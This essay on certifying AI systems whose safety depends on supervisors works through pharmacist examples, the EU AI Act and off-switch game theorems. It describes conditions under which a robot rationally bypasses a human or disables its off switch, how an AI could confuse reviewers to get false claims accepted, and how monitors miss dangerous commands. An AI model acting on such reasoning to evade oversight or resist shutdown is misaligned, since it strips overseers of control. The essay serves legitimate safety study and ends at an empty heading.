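# Certifying AI systems whose safety depends on who supervises them

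## What it means for an AI system to be safe only under supervision

Some AI systems are safe enough to use only while a competent supervisor, such as a pharmacist, driver, programmer or second AI system, checks their work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who automate part of a dangerous job, such as diagnosis or driving, have usually treated human oversight as a central safeguard. Certifying such a system means vouching for the machine and its supervisor together, and the supervisor changes from one workplace to the next.

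In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system reads patients' records and drafts medication orders, and a pharmacist approves, corrects or rejects each draft before a nurse acts on it. One draft in 500 would harm the patient. If the pharmacist catches 95% of the harmful drafts, one order in 10,000 does harm. If the pharmacist catches only 60%, the rate is one in 1,250, which is eight times as high even though the software is identical. At 2,000 orders a day, the better pharmacist misses one harmful order every five days, and the weaker one misses eight in the same period.

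The pharmacist is the *supervisor*: the person, team or AI system that watches an AI system's behaviour and can correct or stop it. The share of harmful errors that the supervisor notices and stops is the *catch rate*. Write e for the share of drafts that are harmful and c for the catch rate, and the share of orders that do harm is

h = e × (1 − c)

The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after supervision and any other safeguards. It is proportional to 1 − c, where c is the catch rate, so even a small drop from a high catch rate can greatly increase harm. A drop from 95% to 90%, for example, doubles it. To make up for the weaker pharmacist by improving the software alone, the company would have to cut harmful drafts from one in 500 to one in 4,000.

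The formula ignores harm the pharmacist causes by mistakenly changing a correct order, and it counts all harmful errors equally. If the 5% of errors the pharmacist misses are mostly lethal, a 95% catch rate is much worse than it sounds.

### The general form of the guarantee

A *supervisor-dependent guarantee* is a safety claim that holds only if the supervisor meets stated conditions. Its general form is:

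*For supervisors of kind S, working in conditions C, harm stays below x.*

In the hospital, S might be licensed pharmacists with a year on the wards and a day's training on the software. C might be no more than 40 orders an hour, with the patient's laboratory results on the screen. x might be one harmful order in 10,000.

The claim that the system drafts a harmful order at most once in 500 concerns the system alone. A tester can check it against old cases without a pharmacist, and it should hold in any hospital with similar patients. The supervisor-dependent claim applies only if a condition about the supervision is met. When that condition isn't met, harm might still be low, or it might be close to the unsupervised rate of one in 500, and nobody has evidence either way.

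Defining S by the result makes such a guarantee trivially true. If S is "pharmacists who catch 95% of harmful drafts", it follows by arithmetic that they will keep harm to one in 10,000, but a hospital can't tell from that description whether its own pharmacists qualify. S and C therefore have to consist of things the hospital can check beforehand, such as licences, training and workload, and somebody then has to show by testing that people who meet the description do catch 95% of harmful drafts.

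The eightfold gap between the two pharmacists is invented, but a real experiment found almost the same gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which used Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, swapped a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers therefore let through 910 dangerous commands, just under eight times the reviewer's 116.

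Anthropic was arguing for making the automated reviewer the new default, and the testers' own code was not at risk, so a programmer supervising an agent on a real project might well do better than 13.6%. The comparison still shows how much the safety of one agent can change when only the supervisor is different.

### What has to be true of the supervisor

A supervisor-dependent guarantee assumes that the supervisor can notice an error and stop it. To notice it, she needs the competence to recognise it, the information that reveals it, and to be paying attention when it appears. To stop it, she also needs time and authority. Other lists of conditions differ. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds willingness to intervene and the feasibility of an intervention, given its effort and cost.

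Competence fails when, say, a pharmacist moves from an adult ward to a children's ward, reads the draft carefully and approves it because she doesn't know that an ordinary adult dose is dangerous for a 12-kilo child. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a similar problem among programmers. They gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent that sometimes delivered silent defects, which are errors that the automatic checks did not expose. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the trend is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents, unlike programming experience, made no measurable difference.

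Asking supervisors whether they can do the job doesn't help much either. In 79% of cases where participants missed or failed to fix a silent defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

How closely a supervisor checks depends on when they are checking as much as on who they are. A pharmacist who would spot an overdose in a child's prescription at nine in the morning may approve it when it is the 180th draft of her shift and the first 179 were fine. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People who must keep approving things stop looking at them closely.

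Even a sharp, rested pharmacist cannot catch an overdose that only the patient's kidney function would reveal if her screen shows just the drug and the dose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents: a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the 3% alone is weak evidence that users review them less carefully. But if the two figures do reflect effort, users look hardest at the plans, where a bad command isn't visible.

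The same supervisors can succeed when they have better information. In the programming study, participants readily identified faulty code when a failed check and a comment pointed to the problem.

A supervisor cannot keep up when drafts arrive every ten seconds and each takes a minute to check. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a practical obstacle to any human oversight of agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer the checking itself took.

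A pharmacist may notice an overdose but be unable to act because only the prescribing doctor can cancel the order, and the doctor is in surgery. Formal permission to intervene isn't always enough either. Habli and colleagues mention workplaces where people don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decision. A pharmacist who is allowed to reject orders has good reason not to if their manager counts every rejection as a delay.

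All five premises must hold at once for the same order. If a pharmacist catches 95% of harmful drafts when she reads them properly, but approves one in five drafts unread, she catches only 76% overall, and harm rises from one order in 10,000 to about one in 2,100.

The premises can also weaken together. Mitchell and colleagues argue, based on earlier research on automation, that long use of AI systems erodes the skills and vigilance needed to supervise them. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that people keep their competence by practising, and the AI system now does the work they used to practise on. If that is right, a guarantee that is true when the hospital installs the software can be false two years later, even with the same software and staff.

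### Who makes the claim and who makes it true

The company that sells the drafting software claims that it is safe, but the hospital determines whether that claim is true by deciding who works at the pharmacist's desk, for how long, and with how many orders in the queue.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls these two parties the *provider* and the *deployer*. According to *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, a provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is one that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets down in its instructions and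 other documents, so the statement of intended purpose is a natural place for the provider to write down S and C.

Three other parties check on the provider and the deployer:

- An *auditor* examines whether an organisation's practice matches what it has claimed or what a rule requires.
- A *certifying body* assesses a product against set requirements and issues a certificate if it passes. The Act's term is "conformity assessment body", which covers third-party testing, certification and inspection.
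- A *regulator* enforces the rules and can act against products that break them.

Once a system is on sale, the European Commission makes authorities responsible for watching the market, deployers for ensuring human oversight, and providers for monitoring how their product performs. The definitions alone do not determine who is liable when supervision fails.

A *certificate* is a body's formal statement that a product, person or organisation met stated requirements when the body assessed it. An *audit* is an examination of records and practice against a claim or standard, and it can be shallow. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) imagine a checklist with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the supervisor about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's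 output. A hospital could tick both boxes and still employ the pharmacist who catches 60%. Their alternative is to have supervisors monitor the system for a set period and to record whether they detect bad outputs and override them. This is far more informative, but it costs a lot and needs people trained in experimental methods, and the results may not carry over to the next hospital.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Habli and colleagues quote the definition in a British defence standard, under which the system must be acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire, and other dangerous industries adopted them after their own accidents. Critics say there is no robust evidence that safety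 cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues accept this, and also that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork.

Its attraction here is that the argument has to cover the whole system, human operators included. For the hospital it would need three pieces of evidence:

1. The software drafts a harmful order no more than once in 500.
2. Pharmacists of kind S, in conditions C, catch 95% of those.
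3. This hospital has such pharmacists and such conditions.

A certificate for the software alone would cover only the error rate.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now complete pieces of work too long for anyone to redo as a check. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish several times faster than a person would. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's mostly software tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that those tasks could not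 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. A programmer who has half an hour to approve two days' work will look at whatever is easy to inspect rather than redo the work.

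One response is to demand systems that are safe with no supervisor at all. That must be right for some uses, and *Regulating AI Agents* adds a commercial reason for it: supervision is costly and reduces the autonomy that makes agents useful. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so somebody has to judge its actions while it works. Anthropic has given much of that job to another AI system. This changes S but does not remove it. The automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

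Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and relies on that oversight particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties. The European Commission now says they will start on 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group. Providers and deployers therefore know when oversight must be effective, but it is much less clear what would count as effective in a test. Langer and colleagues warned in 2025 that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant.

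## Finding out which parts of a guarantee depend on the supervisor

The wording of a safety claim often doesn't show whether the claim depends on the supervisor. Suppose the company that sells the medication software claims that no order reaches a nurse without a pharmacist's approval, and that at most one order in 10,000 is harmful. If the hospital then replaces its careful pharmacist with one who approves every draft unread, the first claim still holds, although approval no longer protects anyone. The second becomes false, because the rate of harmful orders is now 20 times the promised limit.

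An evaluator can test whether a guarantee depends on the supervisor in ways it doesn't state by keeping the AI system fixed, changing one assumption about the supervisor, and checking whether the guarantee still holds. The assumptions have to change one at a time, because if a hospital cuts its supervisors' training and doubles their workload together, and harm rises, nobody can tell which of the two changes the guarantee should have mentioned.

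With a real product, every such change requires another trial with people. A theorem is easier to test because its premises about the supervisor are explicit, so anyone can change one and recalculate. The theorems below assume idealised people, so their numbers do not apply to a hospital, but the theorems show how much a guarantee can depend on assumptions about people without anyone noticing.

### A machine that leaves its off switch alone

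An AI system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person stop it anyway. In the game, a robot considering an action moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether the action is good for her. She knows whether it is, but can't write down her preferences completely for the robot.

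Let U be the action's value to the human, with shutdown worth 0. A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. By Theorem 1, waiting for such a human to decide is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. A rational human stops only actions that would have hurt her, so the robot loses nothing by letting her decide.

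Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action when it is bad. The robot prefers to wait by a margin of 4.

Now keep the robot's view of the action fixed and change the human. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a person who makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability p. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth

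0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

Acting is worth 2. Waiting is worth 5 if the human errs 10% of the time (p = 0.1), but only 2 if she errs 40% of the time (p = 0.4). Above 40%, a robot acting in the human's interest does better by bypassing her. The claim "this machine does not resist shutdown" therefore holds only if the people supervising the machine err less than 40% of the time.

The 40% limit on human error falls as the robot becomes more confident. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot leans towards acting, waiting for the human is worthwhile only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will therefore bypass a human who errs 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt at all has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational human. Designers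 could build in more doubt, but the same paper shows that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful.

The two kinds of human error also have very different effects. Let r be the share of good actions that she wrongly stops and m the share of bad actions that she misses. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − r) − 4m. If she never stops a good action, this stays above 2 for any m below 1. With a human who misses 99% of bad actions, waiting is worth 2.04 and acting 2, so the robot still waits and nearly every bad action goes ahead. The robot has a reason to bypass people who block good work, and hardly any reason to bypass people who approve everything. A certifying body therefore can't treat a machine's acceptance of shutdown as evidence that the supervised system does little harm. (The margin of 0.04 would also vanish if asking cost the robot anything.)

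Strictly, p is the robot's estimate of how often the human errs. A robot that underrates a good pharmacist would bypass her, and one that overrates a bad pharmacist would wait and follow her mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on human override, lists an irrational human and an overconfident agent among the conditions that weaken the result. It also cites earlier work in which an agent with mistaken beliefs about the human's rationality or values resists correction. A tester therefore has to vary the actual supervisor separately from the robot's estimate of her.

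Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did allow for human error, but of a mild kind. Their fallible human lets the action proceed with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 2 she chooses wrongly 38% of the time when the stakes are 1 and only 0.7% of the time when they are 10, so her mistakes fall mostly on choices that hardly matter. A tired pharmacist isn't like that. She may miss a fatal overdose as easily as a trivial one if both look like ordinary numbers on the screen. The paper has its own example of someone who shouldn't get a switch at all, a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

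The game also consists of a single decision, so the human doesn't get tired, and she always responds when the robot waits. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is a more general model in which the human can choose to trust the machine without checking. It reduces to the off-switch game only if the human always chooses to oversee, so the original theorem assumed an attentive human as well as a rational one. In the off-switch game, the robot can also learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of this information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

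### A rational supervisor who lacks a fact

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational and changes what she knows. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

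| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running code. A user on version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to her on average. A user on version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth (5 − 1)/2 = +2. The policy as a whole is worth 1. Every refusal is rational, but half of them block legacy code that would have worked.

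The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code gains 1 on average and loses 1 at worst. When the assistant does ask, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0 with good reason. This arrangement serves her best, with an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, even though the assistant sometimes bypasses her.

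If the user can also see the type of code, always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest value possible. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI loses nothing by always deferring when the human has all the relevant information the AI has. Theorem 1 of the original game relied on that assumption about information. More rational users would not fix the failure, because the user in the example makes no mistakes.

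Giving a supervisor more information can make a well-meaning assistant defer to her less. In a variant of the example there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two other types of code. When the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant asks about both types. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one type without asking. Her average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the extra digit allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves fewer questions. Giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference.

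Testers cannot safely assume that a system's results with partly informed supervisors will fall between its results with supervisors who see almost nothing and those who see everything, at least if the system adapts to its supervisor. If half the hospitals will show pharmacists the laboratory results but not the patient's weight, somebody has to test the system with that screen.

The user in the file example also reasons unusually well. She knows the assistant's policy and works out what it means when the assistant asks a question. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who infers nothing from the fact that the AI is asking, and found that giving this person more information can make the outcome worse.

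*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed, and its sensors show that the shelf's bracket is giving way. The operator can't see the bracket and estimates a 30% chance of a hazard. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would tell the robot to go ahead if it asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and most likely the stack topples into the aisle.

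If the operator had put the chance of a hazard at 35%, she would have expected a loss of 14.5 and stopped the robot. She would also have stopped it at 30% if she had understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong. So a guarantee that "the system asks a human when it detects a hazard" depends on what the human takes the question to mean. If hospital software attached a warning to every draft, pharmacists would soon learn that a warning means nothing. Tong's analysis of repeated rounds is more hopeful, since the operator can learn from past questions and outcomes what the robot's questions imply, but a few stacks may topple before she does.

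### Obedience and vigilance

The off-switch models leave the human's duties inside a formula for how she chooses. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define them separately from the machine's. Their example is a chatbot whose makers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Such a chatbot might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after she has closed the old one. The definitions are:

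- **Obedience** is a duty of the machine. Whenever the human requests shutdown, the machine shuts down, along with any other agents it has set up.
- **Vigilance** is a duty of the human. She requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, the expected result of letting the machine continue is worse than the expected result of stopping it. She may also request shutdown when there is no need.
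- **Caution** is another duty of the machine. It must keep things in a state where shutdown does no harm on average. Otherwise a machine could make itself so indispensable that a sensible person would never dare to stop it.

Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such a system benefits the human on average, meaning that her expected utility is at least zero.

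A further theorem by Carey and Everitt drops the caution condition and shows that the other two, obedience and ensuring vigilance, are both necessary. Call a system *non-obstructive* if the human does at least as well with it running as she would by shutting it down, and if this stays true when her wishes change and she behaves differently as a result. The theorem covers every such change that does not itself make her less vigilant. Over that range, a system is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

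Suppose the medication software never sends an order that a pharmacist has rejected. The software is then obedient, and a tester can establish that in an afternoon by using a script to reject a few thousand drafts. This test doesn't measure the pharmacists' vigilance, which a tester can observe only by watching them work. Carey and Everitt write that shutdown instructability is "explicitly a joint property of the agent and human", so a system that has it with one supervisor may not have it with another.

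The machine's and the supervisor's duties partly overlap, because the machine has to *ensure* that the supervisor is vigilant. It must not obtain approval by threatening or deceiving her, or by withholding information. So when a pharmacist approves a bad order, an investigator needs to know whether she was tired or the software presented the order misleadingly. Both count as failures of vigilance, but only a misleading presentation is a reason to change the software.

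A pharmacist can meet the definition of vigilance without catching any harmful drafts. Suppose that 499 of 500 drafts are worth +1 each, one is harmful and worth −100, and a rejected draft counts as 0. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the harmful draft, each draft is worth (499 − 100)/500, or about 0.8, on average. A pharmacist who approves all 500 is therefore vigilant, and the benefit theorem holds because patients gain on average. Carey and Everitt's guarantee concerns only average benefit, so a hospital that has promised to keep harm below one order in 10,000 needs a further premise about what its pharmacists can see.

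Vigilance is also impossibly strict, because it must hold with probability one and real people sometimes look away. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the requirement is strict and leave open how closely it must be met in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on their benefit theorem and shows that the guaranteed benefit shrinks in proportion to errors in the machine's objective and in its control. This is an improvement because it allows for errors in the machine, but the result still assumes an overseer who shuts the system down whenever she should.

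### How many mistakes a review can absorb

The theorem in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) takes the supervisor's mistakes into account. An AI system makes a claim that the supervisor couldn't verify in full, for example that a long conference schedule contains no clashes. In each round, the supervisor picks a detail to check, such as whether one speaker's two sessions overlap. The AI points to the relevant entries, and she compares them with the original records. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or she reaches her limit on rounds first. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

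A review is *(δ, γ)-certified* if the known bounds on everybody's errors guarantee two things. It accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI answers, and it rejects a true claim from an honest AI with probability at most γ. Three numbers go into the guarantee:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the reviewer carries out a check correctly.
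- a is the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

The review is sure to catch a false claim in a given round only if the reviewer does the check properly and the check happens to expose the error. The false claim therefore passes the round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). A true claim is sure to pass if the AI answers adequately and the reviewer makes no mistake. A review of n checks is certified if

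[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ ≤ δ and (a × c)ⁿ ≥ 1 − γ

Adding checks makes the condition on the left easier to meet and the one on the right harder, because each extra check gives a reviewer another chance to reject something true by mistake.

In this example, q = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1. The AI always answers adequately, so a = 1, and the reviewer has time for at least ten checks. Only the reviewer varies.

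| Reviewer's error rate per check | Fewest checks that keep false acceptance to 1% | Most checks that keep false rejection to 10% | Review lengths certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | no limit | 7 or more |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 7 to 10 |
| 2% | 7 | 5 | none |
| 3% | 7 | 3 | none |
| 5% | 8 | 2 | none |

The break-even error rate is just under 1.5% per check. A reviewer who errs on 1% of checks can give a certified review, but one who errs on 3% cannot, whatever the review's length.

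The table also shows that the guarantee fails on false rejection when the reviewer errs 3% of the time. Seven checks still keep false acceptance just below 1%, but they might reject 19% of true claims. A hospital that could tolerate rejecting one true claim in five would set γ at 0.2, and this reviewer would then qualify with exactly seven checks. The bound on false rejection also requires the AI to answer properly, while the bound on false acceptance holds even if the AI lies.

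"None" in the table means that these bounds don't prove the review good enough. A real review might still meet both targets, because the bounds assume that every mistake helps a false claim pass or makes a true one fail. Real mistakes may mostly make claims pass, or mostly make them fail, whether or not the claims are true. A rule that let the reviewer repeat a failed check might also tolerate more errors than one that rejects immediately.

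A value of 0.5 for q is realistic for some tasks and far too high for others. One standard randomised test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong answer at least half the time. In a schedule with 100 requirements and a single clash, a randomly chosen check finds the clash only one time in 100. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to bring false acceptance down to 5%. Such a reviewer would almost certainly make a mistake on at least one of them, so the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct schedule is close to zero.

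The reviewer's error rate depends on the task as well as the person. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix multiplication that take the same total effort, with targets of at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error if done correctly, but in their example the reviewer gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so false acceptance can reach 6.2%. Five small randomised checks meet both targets, lowering false acceptance to 3.3% and keeping false rejection below 9%. The figures for mental effort are assumptions, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets.

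Nobody has yet shown that people can carry out such checks reliably enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. Comparing two entries in a schedule is much easier than judging a command, but keeping the error rate below 1.5% would still be hard for somebody four hours into a shift.

An average error rate wouldn't be enough, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because c has to hold at every point in the review and against an AI that makes its answers hard to check. Suppose a reviewer errs on 0.5% of clearly presented checks and 5.5% of confusing ones. If one check in ten is confusing, her average is 1%, and she seems to qualify for seven to ten checks under the table. But if the AI makes every answer confusing, her error rate rises to 5.5%, which is too high for a review of any length, and a trial with a cooperative AI would never reveal this.

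Reviewers also do worse when the questions get harder, including when the reviewer is an AI system. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model defended its answers and a smaller model questioned it. On a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model accepted 15% of wrong first answers and 67% of right ones without any revision. With the same two models on a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The smaller model followed no prescribed checks, so these rates don't measure q or c, but they do show that calling a reviewer competent means little without specifying the task.

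### When the supervisor reports the harm

In some designs people's main job is to report harm after the fact, and the system adjusts itself in response. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a guarantee of this kind. An AI agent has several possible actions, among them a safe default such as doing nothing. Overseers, who may be people or smaller AI models, score each action, and the agent pays a penalty for choosing one whose scores differ a lot from those of the default. A number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. After every step the system updates it:

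new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the highest average harm the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious when ℓ is above α and bolder when it is below. Overman and Bayati prove that, whatever situations the agent meets, average harm is at most α plus a start-up term that shrinks over time.

The proof assumes that somebody observes the harm accurately. If each report can be wrong by up to σ, the long-run guarantee weakens from α to α + σ. With a target of 0.05 and reports that are off by up to 0.02, the guarantee is only 0.07. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the extra σ shrinks as reports accumulate.

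Unreported harm biases the measured harm rate, and this bias doesn't average out. Suppose a hospital sets the target at one harmful order in 10,000 and its incident reports miss 40% of harmful orders. The system stops becoming more cautious once *reported* harm falls to the target, when actual harm can be as high as one order in 6,000. The software has worked as designed, and the dashboard shows the hospital meeting its target.

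Errors in the overseers' scores cause a different problem, because ruling out harmful actions then takes a higher λ. Let B be the largest advantage any action can have over the default by the agent's own estimate, and κ the smallest penalty a harmful action would receive if all scores were accurate. If the overseers' combined scoring error is at most s, a λ of B / (κ − 2s) is enough to rule out harmful actions. With B and κ both equal to 1, the formula gives a λ of 1 for accurate scoring, 2 for an error of 0.25, and 5 for an error of 0.4. Poor overseers therefore make the system overly cautious at first, since a higher λ makes it choose the default more often. At an error of 0.5, the formula no longer gives any safe λ.

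Overman and Bayati note that a long-run average is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Their guarantee also assumes that the default action is harmless, but doing nothing is harmful when a hospital patient needs an antibiotic within the hour.

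## Describing the supervisor that the guarantee assumes

In a theorem, the premise about people can be numerical, such as an error rate below 1.5% per check. Companies that sell real systems are more likely to write that a competent human oversees the system, which an inspector cannot check. A condition is checkable if two inspectors who visit the same hospital on the same day would agree on whether it is met. They would agree on whether the supervisor is a licensed pharmacist with at least a year on the wards, but they could disagree on whether the pharmacist is competent.

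A usable description of the pharmacist covers her qualifications, her training on this software, her caseload, the time she has for each decision, what her screen shows, how long she may work without rest, her authority to refuse an order, and who takes over when she can't cope. A hospital can look up nearly all of this in staff records, rotas and computer logs. But it can't tell from the logs whether she was paying attention, so it has to use limits on caseload and hours as a proxy.

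### What the existing lists cover

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
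- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

All five items concern what the product makes possible, so software could meet them even if the pharmacist supervising it is exhausted. The Act does, however, separately give deployers duties about whom they assign to supervise it.

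Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. By their definition, a supervisor is effective if and only if she has:

- **causal power**, meaning that she can really change what the system does or what follows from it;
- **epistemic access**, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and reduce it;
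- **self-control**, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it out, which rules out somebody too tired or bored to concentrate;
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

Competence isn't on this list because Sterz and colleagues treat it as making the other conditions more likely. They find Article 14(4) poorly organised. It singles out automation bias but leaves out exhaustion and motivation, and it mentions the system's output but not its input. For the pharmacist, the input can matter more, because a drafted dose may be correct for the 70 kg patient in the record when the actual patient is a child who weighs 12 kg.

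*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides the supervisor's job into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available, the supervisor detects it, and she interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds if she is capable of acting and a workable action exists. The division is useful because each failure has a different remedy. If a kidney test result never reaches the supervising pharmacist's screen, the hospital needs a better data connection. If the result appears in small grey type and she misses it, the screen needs a redesign. If she reads it but misjudges what it means for the dose, she needs training.

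| Problem | Article 14(4) | Sterz and colleagues | *Keeping an Eye on AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is exhausted | Not mentioned | She lacks self-control | She may not detect the problem |
| She doesn't want to intervene | Not mentioned | She lacks fitting intentions | She lacks the capability to intervene |
| Intervening takes too long | Not mentioned | She may lack causal power | Intervention isn't feasible |

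*Keeping an Eye on AI* also describes more than one supervisor. Someone must watch individual outputs as they appear, someone else must watch for trends, and compliance staff must enforce the rules. A pharmacist who sees one draft at a time can't tell that the software has begun to overdose one kidney patient in 300. A specification that described only her would therefore be incomplete, however good she is.

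Inspectors can see a supervisor's incentives but not their intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from supervising badly, and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. A hospital can at least avoid punishing supervisors for making the right decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

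None of these lists contains a number. Sterz and colleagues defend vague words such as "sufficient" by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. That is a good reason to leave numbers out of a general definition, but somebody still has to supply them for each product. A European standard on oversight that might help is still a draft. *Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a template with spaces for the supervisor's abilities, authority and decision thresholds. Its worked example on hiring describes a manager with "some training" in the AI system, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a given manager meets that description.

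### The four-second pilot

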